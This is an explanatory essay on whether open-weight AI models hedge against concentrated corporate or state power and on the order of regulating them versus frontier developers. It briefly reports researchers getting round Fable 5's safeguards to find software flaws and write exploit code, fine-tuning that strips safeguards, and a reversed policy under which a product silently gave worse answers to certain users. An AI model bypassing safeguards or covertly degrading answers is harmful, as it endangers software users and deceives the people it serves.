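# Open-source AI as a hedge against concentrated power, and whether to restrict it before or after regulating frontier developers

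## Open weights, frontier developers and the question of order

Anyone can download an open-weight AI model, alter it and run it on their own hardware. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China publish such models, as do Google and Nvidia in the United States, while Anthropic lets the public use its models only through a service it controls. Many people value open weights as a hedge against concentrated power, because if a handful of companies or governments came to control advanced AI, everyone else would still have working copies of some of it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists "diffusion of power" among the four main benefits of these models. But criminals can download the same files, and nobody can take them back. Governments could impose binding rules on the companies that build the most capable models and on open releases, and people disagree about which should come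 first.

### What a download gives

A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. The developer chooses an architecture, which is the layout of the calculations, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are useful. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes weights as learned parameters that overlay the architecture to produce an output from a given input. Training a model takes enormous resources, but copying its weights takes almost none.

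The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights, and customers send text to a server and get text back. The public can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's V4 Flash. Strictly, open-source AI requires more than downloadable weights. Under version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition, the developer must let people use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) cites the models of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, as one of the few examples of this fuller openness. People routinely call Meta's Llama open source, but it does not meet the definition, as The Decoder reported.

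Frank argues in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* that the difference between open weights and fully open source does not matter for most purposes, because the weights alone give users lower cost, control and room for customisation. He is probably right for a business choosing a model. The missing data and training code matter somewhat more for a hedge against concentrated power, because someone with only the weights can use the current model without its developer but still needs somebody to build the next one.

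*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five ways open weights differ from a closed service. Access is broader, because limits on who may hold the file are hard to enforce. Holders can change the model, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples) or compressing it to fit a smaller machine. They can run it locally, so a hospital need not send patient records to an outside company. The developer cannot withdraw existing copies, and by default it does not see how people use them. Customers of a closed service get at most some of this control. Some developers sell fine-tuning, but on their own terms, and they can monitor a customer's account, block it or retire the model.

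People who can change a model can also remove its safeguards, which worries critics of open weights but appeals to some users. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, points out that fine-tuning can remove safeguards at minimal cost, and that well-meaning users sometimes do this by accident. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models on their own machines, found members who seek out models without safeguards because they reject a company's authority over acceptable use.

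Downloading a model does not make its user fully independent, though, because the biggest models need data-centre hardware, and anyone who rents it depends on the provider. Companies that host open models know which models they are running, and Kapoor and colleagues note that developers might work with them to monitor use. Licences can also forbid certain uses, but the evidence that such terms work is poor. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition.

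### From OpenAI's promise to the dispute of 2026

OpenAI began with a promise of openness, but one of its founders, Ilya Sutskever, soon had doubts. In a 2016 email quoted by Willison (2024), he argued that if AI capability took off suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a great deal of hardware. He thought "it will make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and read the "Open" in the name as a promise to share the benefits rather than the science. Scott Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that he also objected to the plan at the time, because he assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had one could be a frontier laboratory. He has since dropped that assumption. The main platform for open models nevertheless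 grew from two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, in 2019 to more than two million models, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Meta offered the first LLaMA to approved researchers in early 2023, but copies soon circulated well beyond them, and Meta released later versions for general download. The argument became prominent in Washington in July 2026, after Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American systems. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open weights, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported, while Microsoft, Nvidia and many other companies signed a letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI later signed it too, as Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development*, but Anthropic did not. Lobbying has continued, and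 in December *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported on an appeal by the Business Software Alliance.

### Frontier developers and three forms of concentrated power

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of its time. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI as particularly capable AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced AI of the day, so any release can change which companies qualify. A company that publishes its models' weights can also be a frontier developer, and OpenAI offers open-weight models alongside the closed ones it sells. The same company may therefore be subject to rules for both frontier developers and open weights.

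Concentration of power here means that a few people, companies or governments control advanced AI and others cannot check them. The lack of checks is a large part of the problem. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, finds concentrated power most problematic where the people affected cannot understand a decision, negotiate conditions, change providers or obtain a review. A very large company is less worrying if customers can leave it and courts can overrule it.

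Writers on the subject tend to treat several dangers as one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates corporate from state concentration, but when judging open weights, it helps to distinguish at least three things the power could consist of.

Market power is the most familiar form of concentrated power. A few firms own the computing capacity, cloud services, data and distribution channels, so they can set prices and terms for everyone who builds on their models. *The AI Risk Spectrum* counts five companies in control of the underlying models. That number looks low now that several Chinese developers publish models not far behind the leading ones, though a few companies still control the computing hardware.

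Control over who may use AI does not require a large market share. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A model already running on a user's own machine cannot be switched off this way. Kapoor and colleagues stress that the developer of a closed model also exercises control every day, by deciding alone what the model will and will not do for people.

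The gravest form of concentrated power is a government or faction using AI to take or keep political or military power that voters, courts or rival armies would otherwise deny it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says his main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has and use them for "permanent military superiority" or for repression at home. He adds that it is irrelevant whether such models have open weights, since the most dangerous one may be trained in secret and given only to an army and a security ministry. If he is right, open weights may do very little to prevent a coup or a conquest, even if they are a good hedge against a company's control over its users.

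All three warrant some caution. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of paths to catastrophe, argues that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, and that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts that outcome, it argues, must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. That seems fair, and people who predict disaster from open weights should have to give the same kind of explanation.

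### What the rules could contain

"Regulating frontier developers" can mean measures of very different strength. The mildest is a duty to publish a safety plan stating what dangerous capabilities the developer will look for and what it will do if it finds them. An audit adds a check by an outsider. Mandatory tests before release go further, because a bad result could keep a product off the market. Liability makes the developer pay for harm after it occurs. Two versions of one Massachusetts bill show how widely such measures can vary. Anthropic supported a version with independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, public reports on the findings and civil penalties. OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions, according to Axios. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists proposals for Congress: mandatory incident reports, audits where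 AI systems help to build new models, liability rules and a government power to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

"Restricting open weights" is just as broad a term. A government could ban all releases of weights, or only those above some threshold of capability. Capability is hard to measure in advance, so lawmakers use proxies. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes draft controls that refer to 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Özcan and colleagues would prefer a tiered system that ties the degree of openness to demonstrated safety. Frank objects that a licensing regime would in effect close all models.

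Other restrictions apply to hosting or using a model rather than releasing it. An article in Lawfare mentions liability for companies that host Chinese models. In October 2026, the US Homeland Security Department ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems (*China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus*, The Korea Times, 2026). The New York Times reported that the White House preferred bans on particular Chinese models to a general ban, as cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

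These measures affect different people. A rule on release applies before copies of a model exist, while a limit on hosting or use applies once they are circulating and binds mainly those who obey the law. Amodei argues that banning American companies from using Chinese models would therefore do nothing about misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". The firms, hospitals and universities that would comply with such a ban are also the ones that would need open models if a few developers became overbearing, so the ban could weaken the hedge a good deal and reduce the danger very little.

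### Four answers to the question of order

Order matters because nobody can recall released weights, so a rule made after a dangerous model has spread is too late for that model. Entrenched power may be as hard to undo, so a restriction that removes open models before the strongest developers are regulated could also do permanent harm.

Both sides agree that developers lose control of model weights once they release them, and even the signatories of the industry letter concede it. The claim that entrenched power would be permanent is a forecast and has less support. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that the concentration of power now under way will be nearly impossible to reverse once established, because advantages in data and computing capacity compound. But the arrival of strong Chinese competitors shows that at least market power can still shift.

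Few people state the question of order in full, so the positions below are partly reconstructed from letters, essays and bills that each deal with one side of it.

The frontier-first position is that binding rules for frontier developers should come before any restriction of open weights. The main concern is that the opposite order would free the largest companies from their cheapest competitors before anyone supervised those companies. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, makes half of this argument when he warns of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the biggest firms. The industry letter makes much the same point. It opposes "premature restrictions on open models" but does not ask for binding rules on the largest developers, which a full frontier-first position also requires.

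Supporters of the open-weights-first position would restrict dangerous open releases without waiting for rules on frontier developers, because a release is the one step that cannot be reversed. Hardly anyone claims this view in public. Alexander writes in the Astral Codex Ten essay that nobody has admitted to leading the campaign for a ban. Policy has come closer to this position than public argument has. The DeepSeek order followed a summer in which, as The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* describes, Washington's testing programme for its own leading developers was voluntary. But the order is an imperfect example, because the department's stated concerns included the transfer of sensitive data to China, and because the order restricts use rather than release.

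A same-time rule applies one set of tests or duties to open and closed models from the same date. Amodei asks for such a rule, with mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models before release and exemptions for weaker ones. The rule is neutral in form but can have unequal results. If a closed developer's model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can put filters around it and monitor the accounts that use it, but a publisher of weights cannot rely on either safeguard. An equal rule might therefore work as a ban on open release above some level of capability. Alexander suspects it would, noting that Anthropic supports open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

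The remaining answer is to restrict nothing until harm is visible. Alexander defends it on political grounds. He argues that the public resents the burden of preparing for a disaster but demands action as soon as a small one has happened, so campaigners should save their effort for dangers that give no warning. He includes a takeover by superintelligent AI among these, but not criminal hacking. Özcan and colleagues reject this approach because they think waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

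In the short run, waiting for harm and regulating frontier developers first both leave open weights unrestricted. The first approach would keep that policy until a visible disaster, while the second would keep it until a law on frontier developers was working. The two are compatible up to a point, since someone can want the largest developers regulated now and still oppose restricting open models until an open model has caused harm.

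## How open weights limit the power of a few developers

Every position on whether to restrict open-source AI before or after regulating frontier developers assumes something about how well open weights protect against concentrated power. They could do so in three ways. Customers who can move to an open model do not have to accept whatever a closed vendor charges or demands. A model running on a user's own machine keeps working if a company or government withdraws closed models. And people who hold the weights can study a capable model without its developer's permission, so knowledge of how such models behave is not confined to a few companies.

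### Exit

Vendors usually charge by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. Suppose a company pays a closed vendor to answer its customers' questions, and an open model could do the job slightly less well. The company has reason to stay only while this holds:

closed price ≤ cost of running the open model + value of the closed model's better quality + cost of switching

The figures below are illustrative, though the running cost is realistic. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) puts the cost of a server that can run a mid-sized Llama 3 model at roughly $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year. In most cases, the table assumes a one-time switching cost of $90,000, spread over three years.

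| Illustrative case, per year | Running the open model | Value of better quality | Switching | Most the closed vendor can charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open model close behind | $180,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $270,000 |
| Open model far behind | $180,000 | $400,000 | $30,000 | $610,000 |
| Customer heavily tied in | $180,000 | $60,000 | $150,000 | $390,000 |
| No open model and a single vendor | none | none | none | $900,000, all that the work is worth |

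Rival closed vendors would also lower the figure in the last row, so open weights matter most where closed vendors are few or follow each other's prices.

The same limit applies to demands other than money. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. It admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this change "carries real costs for us with customers". If a term like that cost the company in the first row $40,000 a year in legal work, the company would do better to leave if the vendor charged more than $230,000.

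*Token Economics for LLM Agents* argues that open models act through "outside-option credibility", meaning that vendors lower their prices because customers could leave, even if none do. A vendor that publishes one price for everybody has to set it low enough to keep the customers who can switch most easily, so those who can't switch as easily also benefit. They lose that benefit when the vendor negotiates with each customer separately.

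Customers can leave a developer without running their own servers, because many companies host open models and sell access to them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured these services in late 2025 and found fairly similar list prices but large differences in speed, compatibility and the length of text they accept. A customer may have to try several hosts, which makes switching harder. List prices can also mislead, because a model with cheap tokens may use many more of them to finish a task, as Chizhik (2026) points out in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*.

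Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, documents a roughly 600-fold decline in token prices between 2020 and 2026. Du also finds a break in the trend in May 2024 and interprets it as the point when competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices. But the timing of the break doesn't establish its cause, and Du estimates that most of that year's productivity gains came from technical progress. The price of DeepSeek-V3 is more direct evidence of competition. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* puts it at about a twentieth of the price of a comparable OpenAI model. That price must have put some pressure on closed vendors, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

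Many customers stayed with closed models even though open ones were much cheaper. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many models. Between May and September 2025, closed models processed about 80% of its tokens at an average price of $1.86 per million, against $0.23 for open models that reached about 90% of their performance. If those customers chose carefully, the extra quality and not having to switch were worth at least $1.63 per million tokens to them on average. Some probably did not choose carefully, since the study estimated that moving work to open models could save the world economy about $25 billion a year. Others had built up chat histories and personal settings that do not transfer easily. Vendors can make switching harder while cutting their prices, so a falling price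 does not prove that customers have become freer to leave.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5 to 0.7% more usage. This figure probably hides much of customers' response to price, because it compares different models, and the best ones tend to be both more expensive and more popular.

Open weights seem to limit developers' power much more in routine work than in the hardest tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compared models by their cost and their error rate on a test of difficult science questions. Open models dominated the low and middle part of the cost range, while closed models made the fewest errors. Vercel, which runs another service for routing requests, found a similar divide in spending. In June 2026, open-weight models handled 29% of its tokens but accounted for less than 4% of spending,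 according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). The four leading US laboratories received 95% of spending, and the price per token of closed frontier models rose by about 12% that month. Part of the rise may reflect customers giving these models harder work, but revenue per token would be unlikely to rise so fast if vendors feared losing their best customers to open models. Vercel later reported that the open-weight share of spending more than doubled in July to almost 9%, so competition from open models may be starting to reach more valuable work.

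### Withdrawal

The developer of a closed model, or a government that can give the developer orders, can end everyone's access with one decision, whereas withdrawing an open model would mean reaching everyone who holds a copy. Users who rely on a hosting company are less secure than those who run their own copy, because officials can order the host to stop, but these users can move to another host, perhaps in another country. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, also notes that freely published software generally falls outside US export regulations, so the export controls that the US government used against Anthropic in June 2026 would be poorly suited to an open model.

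Anthropic had released the two models on Tuesday, 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. The order arrived at 5:21 that Friday afternoon and, by Anthropic's account, did not explain the security concern in detail. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and in response the company switched off both models for everyone.

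The two sides gave different reasons for the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Anthropic says that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could do what Fable 5 did. It ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but if it is right, the order took a product away from its customers while anyone could still download a model with the same ability.

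*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government expanded early access to future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI received a similar request, to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

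None of this would have affected customers running an open model on their own machines. But the disruption to Fable 5's users was limited, because Anthropic's other models stayed online and Fable 5 had been out for only four days. Anthropic objected mainly to the procedure. It says governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Binding rules for frontier developers could have provided such a process, whereas open weights could only have reduced the effects of not having one.

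The combined share of usage on OpenRouter held by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% in January to 33% in June, Dawn reported. By July, closed models from the four leading US laboratories accounted for 23%, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, although their usage was still growing in absolute terms. Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, put the open-weight share at 69.1% for one week in the middle of the year.

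Some customers connected the change with the order. The co-founder of a music start-up told Dawn that the episode "was a powerful moment" for seeing open source as an alternative. But most of the period from January to June came before the order, and Chizhik reports that Chinese open-weight models already had about 61% of OpenRouter's tokens in the spring. According to Vercel, a strong new open model, GLM-5.2, also went on sale four days after the order at about a fifth of the price of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Separating these causes would require daily figures for the customers who had been using Fable 5, which the published shares do not provide.

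The shares also count tokens, so a cheap model that sorts millions of emails outweighs an expensive one that drafts a few important contracts. Tunguz warns that OpenRouter "is not the whole AI economy", and its users are developers who can change models quickly, which a hospital or a ministry often cannot. OpenRouter also mostly sends their requests to models on servers they don't run. Its figures are therefore good evidence that many developers can change supplier, but they don't show how many could keep working if a government ordered the hosts to stop.

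### An insurance policy that others can use

Three months before the order, Dean Ball had described open weights as protection against this kind of government power. Ball had helped write the Trump administration's AI action plan and was by then writing a newsletter on AI policy. He was responding to a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War (the Pentagon), which had designated the company a supply chain risk. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, a March 2026 conversation, Ball says the government had threatened to bar military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, the threat would have stopped Nvidia from selling chips to Anthropic and Amazon from selling it cloud services. Ball did not think the government had the power to go that far, but he objected strongly to the designation.

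Ball had long expected a conflict of this kind. In his view, people will depend on advanced AI for much of what they say and do, and governments will want to control it, partly for legitimate national security reasons and partly because they seek power. People will therefore need something to fall back on, and Ball says "open weight is the insurance policy". He added that foreign governments already feared that an American president could fall out with, say, Brazil, and switch off public services that depended on closed American models. He thought many American companies might now have similar fears, because a government can regulate any commercial relationship.

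People who use open models still depend on hardware. Nathan Lambert, who interviewed Ball and builds open models, guessed that a very large model might need about 80 servers costing $100,000 a day, along with the tools and expertise to make it useful. People who can pay for that probably buy from the kind of supplier that the government had threatened to cut off from Anthropic. Open models protect users much better when they are small enough to run on equipment the users already own.

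Somebody also has to keep producing open models. Ball thought it would be a mistake to rely on the generosity of Google, Meta or the Chinese companies. Both men discussed funding the models through an industry consortium or sovereign wealth funds, though neither sounded confident. Ball expected open models to fall further behind over the next five years and to do well only in the longer run, so they would offer the least protection in the years he considered most important.

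Lambert raised the separate problem that the Department of War can use an open model for any purpose it likes. The vendor of a closed model can set conditions on military use and cut off a customer who breaks them, but a publisher of open weights has only a licence, which an army can ignore. Open weights therefore make a state, as well as its citizens, independent of the developer.

A vendor's refusal is a limited check on a government, which can turn to another vendor and can punish the one that refused, as the dispute with Anthropic showed. But a refusal can at least make the disagreement public, so that courts, legislators and voters have a chance to respond. A ministry that runs downloaded weights does not have to ask anybody, and outsiders may never hear about it. Open weights could therefore remove one of the few checks that private companies provide against a government that wants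 to use AI for repression.

### Inspection and independent knowledge

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made the best-known argument for wide access to complete models. He was replying to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for frontier developers. He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model against misuse, just as nobody can build a computer that cannot send a blackmail note. He concludes that a regulator who insists on such a guarantee must keep the model itself from the public and allow only a narrow service, such as a chat window with filters.

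The people inside the company still have the whole model. They can fine-tune it, study its internal workings and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows. Even the regulator knows less about the model than they do. If AI becomes enormously powerful, Howard argues, everyone who cares about money or power will try to get the same access through theft, bribery or training their own model. Advanced AI would then belong to the richest organisations and the least scrupulous ones. He calls this difference in power "unsustainable", because large differences in the past have led to violence and the subjection of whole societies.

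The first half of the argument holds up well. People with the weights can do more than people with a chat window, and AI does help build better AI. The prediction of collapse is weaker. If weights leak as easily as Howard expects, the gap between insiders and everyone else should soon narrow. If companies guard their weights well, the gap may last, but then criminals don't get the models either. Howard could reply that thieves would keep their copies to themselves, but he also says that anyone who gets the weights can pass them to friends for free.

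Costs have also risen since Howard wrote. He assumed a leading model would cost about $100 million, which most governments and large companies could afford. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. Fewer organisations can therefore train their own, which makes Howard's worry about a small group of insiders more serious.

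Howard objected to rules for frontier developers as much as to limits on open models. He thinks licences would entrench the existing companies, and that a board deciding who may build such models could become the most powerful body in the world. He would rather regulate harmful uses and require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. So supporters of regulating frontier developers first cannot adopt his argument unchanged. It fits best with modest duties that give outsiders more information. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) also defends openness, and would accept requiring frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations before release and share the findings.

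The same essay says that access to weights lets auditors look for hidden faults and backdoors before a hospital or public agency relies on a model. It calls a closed vendor's promises of privacy or continued access "parchment guarantees", and contrasts them with the technical guarantees that open weights provide. Konwinski gives the example of an Anthropic policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. A customer of a closed service would find such a change hard to detect, while someone who runs a fixed set of weights can at least be sure that the model has not changed since they tested it.

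Studying the weights of DeepSeek or Qwen does not directly show how Claude or GPT works inside. Open models constrain closed developers mainly by giving independent experts models to learn from and to compare with closed ones. In June, Anthropic defended itself partly by claiming that Kimi K2.7 could produce the same exploit as Fable 5. An outsider with the details of the Amazon report could test the claim about Kimi without anyone's permission, but testing Fable 5 required Anthropic's cooperation and, for two weeks, the government's as well. Konwinski thinks independent researchers need much more, and proposes a shared research centre with frontier-scale computing and access to the most advanced models. He concedes that its budget would never match those of the largest laboratories.

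### The letter of July 2026

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the industry letter of 24 July, draws on all of these arguments. It claims that open weights create competition among chip makers, cloud companies and application builders as well as model developers, and that they keep customers from being locked in to one provider. It also warns that having only a few closed models creates "single points of failure", which attackers can breach or which can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

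The June episode supports the concern about single points of failure, since one letter to one company removed a leading model worldwide. But having several competing closed vendors would also reduce that danger, and a popular open model can create a similar problem. If thousands of organisations run the same weights, they share the same flaws, and the publisher cannot force any of them to install a repaired version.

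The letter admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' own. That is a reasonable argument for giving defenders access, but it does not quite show that everyone needs access, since a developer can also give it to selected defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The letter also calls for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", which is close to the view that governments should wait for visible harm.

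Most of the signatories stood to gain from what they asked for. Nvidia sells the processors that run open models, and Microsoft rents out computing capacity. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that want cheaper models. Palantir had announced on 1 July that it would work with Nvidia on custom open-weight models for US government agencies, according to the newsletter AI Central. The number of signatories grew from 25 to more than 270 in two weeks, which suggests that a large part of the industry would rather buy models cheaply than depend on a few vendors. AI Central notes that the proposals in Dario Amodei's reply also suited Anthropic's business.

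These interests may explain what the letter leaves out, though they do not make its arguments wrong. The letter calls for cheaper access to computing capacity for start-ups and researchers but does not mention the few companies that supply it, some of which signed the letter. Wider use of open models would probably increase demand for these companies' chips and servers. A customer who stops depending on a model developer might end up depending more on a cloud company.

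### Whether open weights deter investment

Ball, by then head of strategic futures at OpenAI, made a different case on 17 July 2026, the day after the release of Kimi K3. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI development down. According to Chizhik, Ball accepts that open models spread AI about as fast as closed ones do. But he argues that a developer that spends billions on training needs to earn the money back, and it cannot charge much for its lead if a free model soon catches up. Investors will then stop paying for the next training run. Ball predicts that eventually only states will fund frontier models. Stout quotes him describing such a world as "full AI communism", with AI as public infrastructure.

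Critics replied quickly. Tim Sweeney, the head of the games company Epic, compared Ball to a taco company warning about the geopolitical risks of a new brand of taco. Neil Chilson, a former official at the US Federal Trade Commission, argued that applying AI to real problems is also a form of acceleration, and the developer Krish Ray made a similar point. Ball agreed that this was true in the short run but kept his view about investment.

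Stout's reply discusses the economics in the most detail. He notes that Linux, the free operating system, copied many functions of Windows and macOS, and that companies went on to make money from Android and cloud computing, which both build on it. He also says Ball is inconsistent in claiming both that the frontier is very valuable and that open models will destroy the incentive to reach it. Stout argues that if customers still pay for the frontier, free substitutes are little threat to it, and if they stop paying, they have decided that the extra quality is not worth the price.

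This argument is clever but not decisive. Something can be very valuable and still hard to charge for if competitors copy it quickly, which is the usual reason for granting patents. Ball's claim requires only that open models arrive before the developer has recovered its costs. Linux is also an imperfect comparison, because many contributors can improve an operating system piece by piece, while a frontier model requires a single enormous investment before anybody can use it.

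Ball made some of this argument in March, before he changed employers, so his new job is not enough reason to dismiss it. In the conversation with Lambert, he called a world in which models become commodities "really bleak" and said that relying on companies' goodwill to fund open ones would not work. A person can want open models as a hedge against concentrated power and still think they have serious drawbacks.

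The end point of his argument is the most troubling part for anyone who sees open weights as a hedge against concentrated power. If exit worked so well that no private company could profit from frontier models, governments might become the only organisations able to build them, and they would have no obligation to publish the weights. The spending figures show little sign of this yet, because closed American laboratories still received nearly all of the money Vercel's customers spent in June. Some people would also welcome slower progress at the frontier for its own sake. But the more open weights hold down closed vendors' prices, the more seriously their supporters will have to consider who will pay for the next generation of models, including open ones.

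## How far the protection reaches

An open model can replace a closed one only if it is good enough for the job, somebody has the hardware to run it, and a newer open model appears when it goes out of date. A business looking for a cheaper supplier can usually accept a model that is some months behind the best. A parliament or a rival army facing a government with much better AI may not be able to accept that lag. The same open model can therefore be a better hedge against a supplier's market power than against a government's political or military power.

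### The lag

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. It compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. They counted the time since that date as the day's lag, then averaged the lags. Their earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

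"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. The researchers resampled the test results many times, recalculated the scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required its central score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 in April 2026. That was above GPT-5, which had scored 150 eight months earlier, but below Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The margins of error are several points wide, so K2.6 can count as level with higher-scoring models under the generous standard.

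Epoch AI also warns that its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving results on the public ones.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has estimated how far open models lag behind the frontier, but only for hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also cautions that open models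 may not repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. On one widely used index, only the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher than K3. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimates that, after its release, open models trail the best closed ones by perhaps three to five months, compared with earlier estimates of six to nine. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that K3 and another open model, GLM-5.3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

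K3 was further behind in hacking. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest closed models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 steps and the leading American models completed 28.5.

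In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag in hacking at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this does not prove that the lag grew after July. Together, these figures suggest that open models are about four months behind in general work and somewhat further behind in hacking, where a government or company trying to seize power might want an advantage.

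### When a constant lag means a growing gap

Suppose that some measure of capability, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, doubles at regular intervals. If open models reach each level a fixed time after closed ones, then:

capability ratio = 2<sup>lag ÷ doubling time</sup>

If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, and open models lag closed ones by four months, the best closed model can complete tasks twice as long as the best open one can. When the closed model can complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, the open one can complete 8-hour tasks. A year later, the figures are 128 and 64 hours. The ratio is still 2, but the difference has grown from 8 hours to 64.

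The ratio of closed models' capability to open models' capability grows if progress speeds up. If capability doubles every two months, the same four-month lag means that closed models are four times as capable as open ones. This assumes that the developers of open models speed up equally, because otherwise the lag would grow too.

| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
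| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 3.4 | 11 |
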